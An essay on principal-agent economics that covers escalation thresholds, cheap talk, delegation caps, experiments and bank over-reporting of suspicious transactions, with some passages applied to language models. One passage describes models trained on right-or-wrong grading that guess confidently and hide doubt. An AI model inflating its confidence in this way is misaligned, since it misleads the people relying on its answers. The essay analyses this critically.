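# Why agents report too much or too little to those they answer to, in organisations and in AI

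## When an agent should refer a matter upward, and what pulls it away from that point

In economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person or body, called the principal. A company's managers are agents of its shareholders, and a doctor is an agent of the patient. The agent usually has private information, meaning things the principal does not know. This is much of the reason for having an agent, since a principal who had to learn everything the agent knows might as well do the work alone. But it also means that the agent must keep deciding which doubts and problems to report, and the principal, who never sees the unreported ones, cannot easily tell whether the agent chose well.

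A bookkeeper who pays the bills for a small building firm receives a timber invoice that is 10% above the quote. The owner may have agreed to better timber on site, or the supplier may have made a mistake. The bookkeeper can pay the invoice or escalate it, which means holding the payment and referring the question to the owner. He would be nearly useless to her if he asked about every invoice, but if he never asks, he will eventually lose the firm a significant amount of money.

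Most organisations deal with this through some form of management by exception, in which staff settle routine matters and send only the exceptions up. The American engineer Frederick Taylor described the idea in *Shop Management* (1911), where he pictures a manager swamped by "an ocean of letters and reports", who initials each one in the belief that this keeps him in touch with the business. Under what Taylor calls the exception principle, the manager receives only short summaries, on which an assistant has already marked any departures, good or bad, from past averages or standards. This works well where there is a standard to compare figures with, but the bookkeeper has to judge how likely it is that something is wrong with the timber invoice, and how likely it must be to justify bothering the owner.

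### The principal's threshold

Let p be the chance that the agent's own decision would be an error. Let A be what a question costs the principal in attention, and H the harm she suffers from an error that nobody referred to her. If the agent settles the matter silently, she loses pH on average. If he asks, she loses A whatever the truth turns out to be. She is better off with the question when pH is greater than A, that is, when

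p > A/H.

Suppose a wrongly paid invoice does the owner as much harm as twenty interruptions, so that A = 1 and H = 20. She then wants to hear about any invoice with more than a 5% chance of error, which means any invoice the bookkeeper is less than 95% confident about. Many of the invoices she wants to see are therefore very probably fine. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove the same rule for language models that hand decisions to people. They also show that any other threshold leaves the principal worse off, provided the agent estimates its own accuracy correctly.

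An agent's referral threshold is the chance of error above which it refers a matter to its principal. An agent whose threshold is too low over-reports, referring matters that the principal, if she knew everything, would rather it had settled. An agent whose threshold is too high under-reports, silently settling matters that she would have wanted to see.

The formula is an illustration, and it assumes that the principal settles every referred matter correctly. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption in a model of a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one. The larger model is right only with probability q, so a referral carries its own expected harm of (1 − q)H, and the threshold rises from A/H to A/H + (1 − q). An owner who would herself misjudge one referred invoice in ten should want to hear only of those with more than a 15% chance of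 error. (Shaikh also allows the small model to work a little longer before it decides, which can be worth more than either asking or finishing at once.)

H also depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an AI assistant that estimates, before asking each question, how much better it would do with the answer. When users could correct its work afterwards, the assistant often concluded that asking would be no better than acting at once and being corrected. If the timber supplier readily refunds overpayments, H may be nearer 2 than 20, which would raise the threshold from 5% to 50%.

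A is not constant either. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention AI agents' questions demanded. They counted one unit for every optional question, up to one more if it was hard to read, and up to another if it was not worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked the answer up. When people compared two conversations with equally many questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this scale 75% of the time about which had demanded more. With simulated customers, a limit of one to three questions per task cut the attention demanded by 36–73%, and the agents still earned 86–94% of the task reward they had earned with unlimited questions. Many of the questions that the limit removed had evidently been worth little, but the reward did fall, so some of them had been useful.

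### The agent's threshold

None of this describes what the agent will do, because the agent does not pay A or H. Suppose that the bookkeeper suffers a penalty S when a silent error of his comes to light. Referring costs him E in effort or embarrassment, and it also costs him V, the value he puts on deciding the matter himself. Silence then costs him pS on average and a referral costs him E + V, so he refers when

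p > (E + V)/S.

Let S = 10 and E = 0.1. A bookkeeper who does not care about control (V = 0) refers anything with more than a 1% chance of error. One who does care (V = 1) refers a matter only when that chance is above 11%.

| Whose threshold | Values | Refer when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's | A = 1, H = 20 | 5% |
| An agent indifferent to control | S = 10, E = 0.1, V = 0 | 1% |
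| An agent who values control | S = 10, E = 0.1, V = 1 | 11% |

Both bookkeepers fear the same penalty, which is only half the harm the owner suffers. How much each reports depends on the size of that penalty relative to the burden of asking. The indifferent bookkeeper over-reports, even though his penalty is mild, because he hardly minds asking.

If the indifferent bookkeeper receives a hundred invoices, each with a 3% chance of error, he refers them all. This costs the owner 100, while silence would have cost her 60, for three errors. If the bookkeeper who values control receives a hundred invoices at 8% each, he settles them all. The eight errors cost her 160, while a hundred questions would have cost her 100. She notices needless questions as they arrive, but doesn't notice needless silence until an error surfaces. If only half of the errors ever surface, the expected penalty halves and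 the bookkeeper's threshold for referring an invoice doubles, from 11% to 22%.

Much of what influences real agents can be expressed in the terms of this ratio. The wish to keep control is V. Fines that punish only silence, such as those banks face for failing to report suspicious transactions, raise S. Where blame passes to whoever makes the decision, a referral frees the agent from S altogether. This leads to defensive escalation, in which the agent refers a matter to shift responsibility rather than to improve the decision.

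The owner could correct for these quantities if she knew them. A charge of 0.4 on each question would bring the indifferent bookkeeper to exactly 5%, and a penalty of 22 would do the same for the one who values control. But she knows neither these quantities nor p. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) studies a firm in this position. Its gatekeeper diagnoses each customer's problem, then tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. Only the gatekeeper observes how hard the problem is and his own ability. A bonus that depends only on the referral rate does not always produce the best result for the firm, which may also need to pay him for the number of customers he handles.

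### Why the principal cannot simply ask for p

Taylor got information from workers by tying it to their pay. They wrote their hours on the same card as the facts the planning office needed, and the office did not enter a man's pay until he had filled in the rest correctly. This method works for facts that somebody can check, but nobody can check whether the bookkeeper really thought the timber invoice had a 3% chance of being wrong.

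His report of p is cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as communication that is costless, non-binding and unverifiable. Such talk can still carry information. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm that wants to put a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job if her ability is high and in an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally also prefers the job that suits her ability, she tells the truth and the firm believes her. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy. But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm will learn nothing from her claim.

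There is also always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd as a prediction about people who share a language and an interest in the truth, and they are surely right about Sally in the job that suits her. The prediction is less absurd when a bookkeeper has flagged every invoice for a year, because the owner then has reason to ignore the flags.

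Instead of listening to the agent, the principal can delegate, which means giving him the right to decide, sometimes within limits such as "pay anything under £500 without asking me". This saves her attention, but she has to accept the agent's bias, which is the difference between the decision he wants and the one she would want given the same facts.

### Three causes of a wrong threshold

An agent may refer too much or too little because he misjudges p, because his stakes differ from the principal's, or because he worries about how a referral will make him look. These causes can look identical from outside, but they need different remedies.

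Honest misjudgement is a failure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A well-calibrated bookkeeper who says "95% sure" about a hundred invoices is right about roughly 95 of them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant error in the agent's confidence shifts his threshold by the same amount. If the bookkeeper sincerely follows the owner's 5% rule but is overconfident by three percentage points, he will stay silent when the chance of error is as high as 8%. Harsher penalties are a poor remedy, since he believes he is already doing what she asked. Shaikh proves a related result for a small model that hands work to a larger one. The small model's excess cost depends on how well calibrated its estimate of success is, and better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule for handing over. Confidence inflation sounds the same to the owner,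 but the agent is hiding a doubt by claiming to be surer than he is.

An agent can refer matters at the wrong point without misjudging them, if its stakes differ from those of whoever it answers to. *Gatekeepers at Work*, a study of a maternity unit, found that when midwives had more patients each, they referred more of the complex cases to physicians. The simple formula leaves out the work an agent saves by passing a matter on. If that work is included, the threshold for referral falls as the agent gets busier. But the busy midwives were not necessarily over-reporting. Their time was scarce for the hospital too, so the right threshold may also have fallen.

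Concern for reputation can discourage referral or encourage it. Levy, in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, models decision makers who care about their careers and finds that some deliberately consult nobody even when advice is free. Chen, Jungbauer and Satterthwaite (2025), in *Strategic Referrals among Experts*, describe a market where clients choose experts by their record of solved problems. An expert who takes on a case outside his specialty earns a fee now but risks a failure on that record, and this risk gives him a reason to refer the case. Reputation is worth keeping separate from E because the size of its effect depends on what other agents do, although including it in E would not change the arithmetic. Asking a question marks a bookkeeper as weak if only weak bookkeepers ask, but reveals nothing about him if they all do.

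An AI has no salary or career. Its stakes, if it has any, come from what its training rewards, and developers often reward the wrong thing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, "I don't know" and a wrong answer each score one point less than a right answer. In the terms used above, (E + V)/S = 1, so a model that maximises its score should guess however unsure it is. The paper proposes that tests instead state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.95 the deduction is 19 points, so a wrong answer scores 20 points less than a right one and "I don't know" scores 1 point less, which is exactly the owner's trade-off between H and A.

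Even a reward that its designers meant to encourage questions can set an odd threshold. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robot assistants, gives the robot 1 point for rightly staying silent and takes 1 away for wrongly staying silent. A necessary question earns 1 − c, where c is the cost of asking, and a needless one loses c. The accompanying description calls this a strong penalty on missed questions. But if p is the chance that silence would be wrong, silence earns 1 − 2p on average and a question earns p − c, so asking pays only when p exceeds (1 + c)/3. Even if questions were free, the robot would do better to keep quiet until the chance of error passed one third. The point for correct silence is what does this, because a needless question forfeits it; it plays the part of V. (The calculation takes one decision at a time, while the actual training runs over whole days.)

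Rewards can also damage a model's estimate of p. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), training on right-or-wrong rewards often worsens calibration. Its proposed method has the model state its confidence in each answer and adds a Brier score to the reward, which penalises the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome. This improved calibration substantially while maintaining accuracy. Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore favour guessing over admitting doubt and also make the model worse at noticing when it should doubt. Nobody can tell from a single confident wrong answer whether the model hid a doubt or had none.

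## How much a biased adviser reveals, and when to hand over the decision

The firm that hired Sally could believe her if she wanted the job that suited her, but not if she wanted the demanding one regardless of her ability. Most agents are somewhere in between and want roughly what the principal wants, but a little more or less of it. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much such an agent reveals in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and much of the later economics of advice and delegation starts from their model.

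Suppose the owner of the building firm sets a budget for each job. Her site manager has inspected the site and knows what the job needs. She knows only that it could be any sum from nothing to £100,000, all equally likely. He would always like £10,000 more than the job needs, because a generous budget makes his work easier, and she knows this. He tells her something, which is cheap talk, and she then sets the budget. Each of them suffers a loss equal to the square of the gap between that budget and the one they wanted, so a large gap is far worse than a small one. If we count £100,000 as 1, the sum the job needs (the "state") is uniform between 0 and 1, and the manager's bias, b, is 0.1.

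### Why honesty unravels

If the owner believed whatever the manager told her, the manager would not tell her the truth. For a job that needs £40,000, he would say £50,000 and get the budget he wanted. If she expects this and subtracts £10,000, he will say £60,000. He can add whatever she subtracts until he reaches the top of the scale, £100,000. He will then report £100,000 both for a job that needs £85,000 and for one that needs £95,000, and she can't tell them apart.

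Honesty breaks down when a biased adviser can shade the truth by a small amount. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) shows this with a case in which the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, so the smallest possible lie is 1/4. A manager with a bias of 3/16 still gains by lying. If the state is 0 and he reports 1/4, the budget is 1/16 away from the one he wants, while honesty would leave it 3/16 away. But if his bias were below 1/8, the lie would overshoot the budget he wants by more than honesty would fall short of it, so he would tell the truth.

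On a continuous scale, vague messages do the same job by making the available lies large. Say that "small job" leads the owner to one budget and "large job" to a higher one. At some state the manager is indifferent between the two budgets; below it he prefers the lower one and above it the higher one. Each message therefore comes from an unbroken range of states and tells her which range the job is in, but nothing about where in the range. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model has this form. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it; the theorem itself stands.)

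Let the two ranges meet at x. When the owner hears "small" she budgets x/2, the middle of the lower range, and when she hears "large" she budgets (x + 1)/2. A manager whose job needs exactly x wants x + 0.1, and this must be halfway between the two budgets:

x + 0.1 = (2x + 1)/4, so x = 0.3.

"Small" means that the job needs less than £30,000, and it gets £15,000. "Large" means anything above that, and it gets £65,000. A manager whose job needs £35,000 says "large" and receives £20,000 more than even he wanted. He might prefer to say "medium" and get £45,000. But everyone whose job needs between £20,000 and £45,000 would then say "medium". Those jobs need £32,500 on average, so the owner would cut the medium budget, and "medium" would come to mean smaller and smaller jobs until the word was no use to anyone.

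The same calculation at every boundary shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. N ranges therefore need more than 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) of the scale, which gives the rule that N ranges are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, two ranges give 0.4 and three give 1.2, so the manager can convey at most two. With b = 0.01, he can convey seven. At b = 0.25, the lower of two ranges shrinks to nothing and the manager can convey no information, even though he and the owner still agree that bigger jobs need bigger budgets.

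A range of length L leaves the owner with an average squared error of L²/12. Her expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, with two ranges, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, with no advice. In money, her typical error (the square root of the loss) falls from £28,900 without advice to £17,600 with two ranges.

The manager has under-reported without lying, by saying "large" when he knows the figure to the pound. This hurts him too, because his expected loss is about 0.041, which is the owner's loss plus b². If he could commit to telling the truth, he would lose only 0.01 and she would lose nothing.

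### Handing over the decision

The owner could also stop asking and let the manager set the budget. He would then spend £10,000 too much on every job, and she would lose b², or 0.01, which is a third of what she loses by listening to him. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, made this comparison in a more general setting and found that a principal should delegate rather than listen as long as the conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

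In the budget example delegation wins whenever talk is informative. With N ranges, the owner's loss from listening is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

For N = 2 the second term already equals b², the entire loss from delegation, and for larger N it is bigger. Once b reaches 0.25 the manager can't say anything credible, so the alternative to delegating is to decide alone and lose 1/12. Delegating loses less than that until b passes about 0.29. If the manager's bias is 0.27, for example, the owner should let him set the budget even though his advice about it would be uninformative.

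I find the advantage of delegation easiest to see when the bias is small. At b = 0.01, the manager's advice can distinguish seven ranges, but the owner's loss is still 0.0033, thirty-three times the 0.0001 she would lose by delegating. For small biases, the loss from advice is roughly proportional to b, while the loss from delegation is proportional to b².

Whether she should delegate depends on her uncertainty as well as his bias. If she already knew that the job needed between £40,000 and £60,000, she could budget £50,000 and expect a loss of only 0.0033, compared with a loss of 0.01 from delegating. She would then do better to keep the decision than to hand it to a manager with the same bias.

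Delegation works only if the owner keeps her word. Suppose a manager with a free hand budgets £50,000 for a job that needs £40,000. An owner who knows his bias can work out exactly what the job needs, and would now like to cut the budget by £10,000. If he expects her to do so, his choice becomes just another message, and he can again credibly tell her only whether the job is "small" or "large". Wolitzky points out that delegation can achieve more than cheap talk because the principal no longer has to respond in whatever way suits her best after hearing from the agent. This is probably also why Dessein found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An agent who fears a veto has a reason to shape his proposals to avoid it.

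### A limit instead of a free hand

The owner can do better by setting a limit in advance than by giving the manager a free hand. If she lets him choose any budget up to £90,000, he still overspends by £10,000 on jobs that need less than £80,000. On the remaining fifth of jobs he spends exactly £90,000, which is what those jobs need on average. The owner's loss falls from 0.01 to about 0.0087. In general the best cap is 1 − b, which reduces her loss to b² − (4/3)b³.

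| Bias b | Ranges the agent can convey | Loss from listening | Loss from delegating | Loss with a cap at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

The cap adds little when the bias is small and a lot when it is large. At b = 0.3, the owner should not let the manager decide without limits but should still let him decide within a cap, and this remains true until b reaches 0.5.

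Bengt Holmström proved that a permitted interval is the best form of delegation in this setting. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed that an interval remains best if the bias varies with the state, but not too much; otherwise the principal should offer the agent just two options. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) treats the problem more generally, as a choice of the set of decisions from which the agent may pick, and shows that an interval is optimal when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. According to the literature reviewed in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* (Dominguez Martinez and Sloof, 2016), the cap in the budget example also does as well as any general mechanism could. Consistent with this, when the manager's bias is 0.28, the cap does better than Dessein's other remedy, an intermediary whose preferences lie between those of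 the principal and the agent. An intermediary with a bias of 0.14 who sets the budget after hearing the manager's advice lowers the owner's loss from 0.078 to 0.060, while a cap on the manager lowers it to 0.049.

The cap lets the manager decide for himself up to a limit. Many firms would add that he should ask the owner above it, but in this model that changes nothing. When he asks, the owner learns that the job needs between £80,000 and £100,000, and her best response is £90,000, which is the cap. He can't credibly be more specific, because the range is too short to support two different messages. He has no reason to ask when the budget he wants is below the limit, because he can already set it himself. His requests are therefore honest, but she learns from them only that he has reached the limit.

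### Yes-or-no decisions

Many of the matters that agents report call for a yes or a no, such as whether to pay an invoice or take on a job, whereas a budget can take any value. Delegation loses its advantage in these yes-or-no decisions. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied a principal who must accept or reject a project on the advice of an agent who leans towards accepting. Their agent sees only a noisy signal of the project's quality, but the same logic holds in a simpler case.

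Suppose a job will bring a firm anything from a loss of £60,000 to a profit of £40,000, all equally likely, and only the manager knows the figure. He likes to have work, so each accepted job is worth an extra £20,000 to him. If he decides, he takes every job except those that would lose more than £20,000. If he only advises, he recommends the same jobs. The owner follows his advice because the jobs he recommends earn £10,000 on average and the ones he advises against lose £40,000. The firm therefore accepts the same jobs whoever decides, and she makes an average of £6,000 per offer. She would make £8,000 if she knew each job's figure herself. Without advice she would make nothing, because the average job loses money and she would turn them all down.

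With a range of possible budgets, the manager has a reason to exaggerate whatever the job needs. In this yes-or-no case, he misleads the owner only about jobs that would lose up to £20,000. She still follows his advice because he also recommends the good jobs, and the jobs he recommends make money on average. If his private gain from each job were above £40,000, they would lose money on average and she would ignore him. She would then earn nothing, whereas delegating the decision to him would lose her money. So in a yes-or-no case like this one, the owner never loses by keeping the decision, and she gains by keeping it when the manager's bias is large.

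Garfagnini and colleagues also found that advice beats delegation when the principal has some information of her own. The agent can then usefully vary the strength of his recommendations. For example, he can tell an owner who may know something about the client, "Take it unless you have heard something bad about them."

### Decisions that depend on each other

A principal with two decisions to make can delegate one and keep the other, which may change what her agent tells her. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, found that the effect depends on how the decisions interact. Suppose a firm must choose how large a crew to send and how much machinery to hire, and more machinery makes a larger crew worthwhile. The manager wants more of both than is profitable. If the owner controls both, the manager exaggerates the size of the job. If he controls the machinery, she expects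 him to hire plenty, which makes a larger crew more profitable for her to send. The crew is then closer to the size he wants without any exaggeration, so he tells her more. Alonso shows that giving up some control in exchange for information can be worthwhile for the owner when the conflict is mild.

With substitutes the effect is reversed. If the manager orders prefabricated walls and the owner sends bricklayers, she sends fewer bricklayers because she expects him to order extra walls, and he exaggerates more to make up for the shortfall. She then does best to let one person make both decisions. Even with complements, sharing control is worthwhile in Alonso's model only if the agent wants to overstate the need, because an agent who wants to understate it communicates too badly.

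Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, applied similar reasoning to a company whose divisions each know their own market but must also coordinate with one another. They concluded that leaving decisions with the divisions can be best even when coordination is extremely important, as long as the managers' own biases are small. When headquarters decides, a greater need to coordinate makes it pay less attention to what each division reports about its market, and the divisions' managers respond by exaggerating more. If the managers decide instead, that need makes them more willing to listen to each other.

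### What the case for delegation assumes

The owner in the budget example knows exactly how biased her manager is, but real principals seldom do. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that if the bias depends on facts only the agent sees, talk may become more informative, and either talk or delegation can be better for the principal. Caps are more robust to uncertainty about the bias. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* considers a principal who could offer agents different amounts of discretion to sort them. If her utility is sufficiently concave, which roughly means that large errors hurt her disproportionately, she should set the same cap for everyone.

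The manager also knows what the job needs before anyone asks him. Deimen and Szalay (2018), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, instead let the expert choose what to find out. An expert who can make the decision learns which option he would like best and chooses it. An expert who has to persuade a principal may prefer to learn what is best for her, and to remain partly ignorant of his own interests, because she will then take his advice seriously. Under the conditions they describe, the principal does better by listening to the expert than by delegating to him. But she has to be able to see what he investigates, even though she cannot see what he finds. If he could investigate in secret, he would have no reason to change what he looks into, and advice would work badly.

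Asking a different question can also help. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two products and wants the customer to buy one but doesn't care which. The customer learns nothing when he says a product is good, because he would say so anyway. But he can be honest about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both sides better off. A second adviser can also help, because the principal can compare the two reports. If she can respond to any disagreement with a decision that both advisers dislike, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth.

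Finally, the manager speaks only once, has no reputation to lose, and is not punished for misleading the owner, who can't check what he says afterwards. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) partly relaxes these assumptions by having one principal face a long series of agents. She then has a reason to keep to the limits she has set, because later agents will know if she breaks them. For small biases, a cap is again the best arrangement. Fines are a larger change, because a message that can bring a penalty is no longer cheap talk.

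### What people do in experiments

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory in the laboratory. The advisers' messages revealed more about the true state than they would in the theory's most informative equilibrium, and the people who received them also relied on them more. Less information got through when the two sides' interests were further apart, as the theory predicts, and average payoffs were close to those in that equilibrium.

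People don't seem to reach this result by dividing the scale into ranges. *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* sums up 25 years of such experiments and reports little or no support for the predicted ranges. Advisers tend to add something to the true figure, like the manager at the start of the budget example who says £50,000 when he means £40,000. A listener who realises this can subtract the excess and recover most of the truth. In theory the adviser should then add more, but evidently many do not.

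Some listeners don't correct enough for an adviser's bias. In the budget example, the owner allows for the manager's bias, so her average budget is £50,000 whether or not she takes advice. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* tested this prediction on Cai and Wang's experiment and found that average decisions departed from it in every version. Along with the extra information they received, listeners were sometimes deceived.

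Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment shows when advisers stop reporting honestly. At the University of Amsterdam, 466 participants played as managers or workers. Managers chose among projects A, B and C, but only workers knew which project was best. In three of four possible states, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, A gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, C gave the manager 10 and the worker 120, and B gave each of them 80. The probability of this conflict was 25%, 40% or 60%, depending on the session.

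Workers were overwhelmingly truthful when their interests agreed with their managers'. When interests conflicted, only 2% to 12% of workers admitted it or declined to give information, and nearly all the rest lied. The theory predicts that at a 60% chance of conflict, messages should convey nothing and managers should always choose A. Workers told the truth more often than predicted, so their messages were still informative in that condition. But managers paid attention to the messages and earned less than they would have by always choosing A.

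When the chance of conflict was 40%, though, managers earned more by listening than by delegating. This fits an equilibrium in which the manager follows a recommendation of C only seven times in eleven, at random, and otherwise picks A. In the conflict state, the worker then expects 80 points from asking for C, the same as he would get from the compromise, B, so he may as well ask for B some of the time. In practice, managers followed recommendations of C less often than that, about 35% of the time. If the manager delegates, the worker can take C without that risk.

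The reason people reveal so much is less clear. Dislike of lying, the obvious explanation, did not strongly predict what individual workers did when the experimenters measured it separately. In 2016, with part of the data, the experimenters concluded that neither honesty nor gullibility seemed to be responsible. By 2026 they gave a modest role to gullible managers, whose presence can make it worthwhile even for a calculating worker to keep messages meaningful. I would not assume that any of this carries over to artificial agents. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) write in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* that whether language models share these human habits is still under study.

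Managers mostly preferred to keep the decision. When they could either listen to the worker or delegate with any limits they liked, they chose to listen 63% to 71% of the time. When they could delegate only without limits, 85% and 94% chose to listen at the two higher levels of conflict. Those who did delegate set tighter limits when conflict was more likely, much as they should according to the theory.

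## Banks that report too many suspicious transactions

The government can fine a bank for staying silent about money laundering by its customers, whereas the site manager in the budget example could tell the owner anything he liked without being punished. Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime so that they look legitimate, and the authorities usually treat the financing of terrorism as part of the same problem. Banks see these transfers as they happen and the government does not, so the government (the principal) depends on banks (its agents) to point out which ones to investigate.

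The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to report every cash transaction above $10,000, which took no judgement. Launderers responded by splitting large deposits into small ones. In 1996 the United States added the suspicious activity report, or SAR, which a bank must file when a transaction looks suspicious to it, for instance when a customer makes several deposits just under $10,000. Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that regulators left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers could not learn a rule and stay just inside it, and so that banks had to keep up with new methods. Banks send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury agency, which shares them with investigators.

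Banks pay fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports (SARs), but not for reporting innocent customers. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million and Riggs Bank $25 million for failing to file. One innocent person whom a bank reported was Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader. Customers can do little about being reported. According to Judge and Kashyap in *Anti-Money Laundering*, the Patriot Act of 2001 widened legal protection for those who file SARs and tightened the secrecy around the reports. A compliance officer needs between half an hour and three hours to complete a SAR. Because that is so little work compared with the penalty for not filing, an agent in that position will report on very slight suspicion.

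### One transaction, step by step

Takáts published the first formal model of this arrangement in 2011. In the model, a single bank handles a single transaction. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the transaction is money laundering.

1. The bank decides whether to look into the transaction, which costs it 1. If it does not look, it learns nothing and cannot file a report.
2. If it looks, it sees a signal, which is either high or low and is right 80% of the time. Laundering produces a high signal with probability 0.8, and a legal transfer produces one with probability 0.2.
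3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it another 1.
4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal. It then decides how hard to investigate. To uncover the truth with probability I, it must spend 20I². If it uncovers laundering it prosecutes, which recovers harm worth 120.
5. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

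The bank can send only two messages, a report or silence, much like the site manager with "small" and "large". Unlike him, the bank doesn't care what its principal, the government, decides to investigate. It only wants to keep its own costs and fines down. Its message is crude because a short form cannot convey everything its staff know about a customer. Nobody can check afterwards what the signal was, so the government cannot reward the bank for reading it correctly.

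A high signal appears in 26% of transactions, but only 31% of those are laundering, because legal transfers are much more common. A low signal appears in the other 74%, of which 2.7% are laundering.

### The two limits on the fine

The government would like the bank to look at every transaction and report only the high signals. Suppose the bank does so. If q is the chance that a transaction is laundering, the government's best level of investigation is

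I = 120q/(2 × 20) = 3q.

It therefore uncovers the truth about a reported transaction 92% of the time, and about an unreported one 8.1% of the time.

The fine has to be high enough to make the bank look. Looking costs 1, and the reports that follow cost 0.26 on average, which makes 1.26 in all. In return, the bank escapes the fine in cases where the transaction is laundering, the signal is high and the government would have found out anyway. The first two conditions hold together for 8% of transactions, and the third then holds 8.1% of the time. The bank looks only if

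0.08 × 0.081 × F > 1.26, so F must be above about 194.

The fine also has to be low enough that the bank stays silent after a low signal. Its risk is then a 2.7% chance of laundering multiplied by an 8.1% chance of discovery, and it saves the cost of a report:

0.027 × 0.081 × F < 1, so F must be below about 456.

The bookkeeper's formula gives the same answer. With a fine of 300, the bank's expected penalty for unreported laundering is 0.081 × 300, or about 24, so it reports any transaction with more than a 1/24 (4.1%) chance of being laundering. Only high signals exceed that threshold. Once the fine passes 456, the threshold drops below 2.7% and the bank reports everything.

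A fine of about 40 would be enough to make a bank report a high signal it had already seen. The rest of the 194 is needed to make the bank look in the first place. Because the government uses one fine for both purposes, a fine large enough to make a bank look may also make it report indiscriminately.

| Fine | What the bank does | Chance that a transaction is laundering and the government prosecutes it | Harm recovered, less all costs |
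|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 52 | Does not look, reports nothing | 3% | 1.8 |
| 194 to 456 | Looks, reports high signals | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Above 456 | Looks, reports everything | 3% | −0.2 |

When the fine is between 52 and 194, neither the bank nor the government can settle on one course of action. With a fine of 100, for example, if the bank does not look, the government investigates every transaction with a 30% chance of success, which makes looking worthwhile for the bank. But once the bank looks and reports, the government cuts its checks on unreported transactions to 8.1%, and the bank would rather stop looking.

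### Why reporting everything is as bad as reporting nothing

A report is informative only because the bank did not report other transactions. If the bank reports them all, the chance that a reported transaction is laundering is 10%, which the government already knew, and the reports convey nothing of the signals the bank saw. The government can then only spread its effort evenly, so it catches 30% of laundering, the same as with no reports. It catches 75% when reports are informative.

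Part of the drop occurs because the government has no good leads and so spends less on investigation, 1.8 per transaction instead of 4.5 in the example. If it still spent 4.5, the chance that a transaction is laundering and ends in prosecution would be 4.8%, well short of 7.5%, so dilution alone causes more than half of the loss. Because the bank now pays to look at and report every transaction, the whole system costs slightly more than the harm it recovers, and in this example it would be better to have no enforcement.

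Takáts calls the rise and fall of prosecutions an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. The collapse is sudden in his model because there are only two signals. Nobody claims that American banks report every transfer, and a real bank, which sees many degrees of suspicion, would lower its threshold for reporting gradually.

The model also implies that the fine should be lower when laundering does more harm. If the recoverable harm were 100 instead of 120, fines between 233 and 548 would work, and the government might reasonably choose 500. If the harm then rose to 120, investigators would try harder, including on unreported transactions, so the bank would run a greater risk of a fine on any transaction it didn't report. The same fine of 500 would now make it report everything. After the attacks of September 2001, the United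 States increased both its investigations and its fines.

### Lower fines and a fee for each report

Lowering the fine can solve this only if some range of fines works, and there may be none. In the example, such a range exists only while looking costs no more than 2.7 times as much as reporting. Suppose new software cuts the cost of filing a report from 1 to 0.2. The fine must then exceed 162 to make the bank look, but any fine above 91 makes a bank that has looked report everything, so no fine can make the bank both look and report selectively.

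Takáts's second remedy is to charge banks for each report. With a fee of 0.8, a report again costs the bank 1, and fines between 194 and 456 work as before. The smallest sufficient fee is about 0.17. The fee works like the charge of 0.4 per question that corrected the bookkeeper who did not mind asking. Each report makes all the others a little less informative, and without a fee the bank has no reason to consider this. When Takáts extended the model to allow degrees of suspicion and of effort, he found that the best outcome generally requires a fee.

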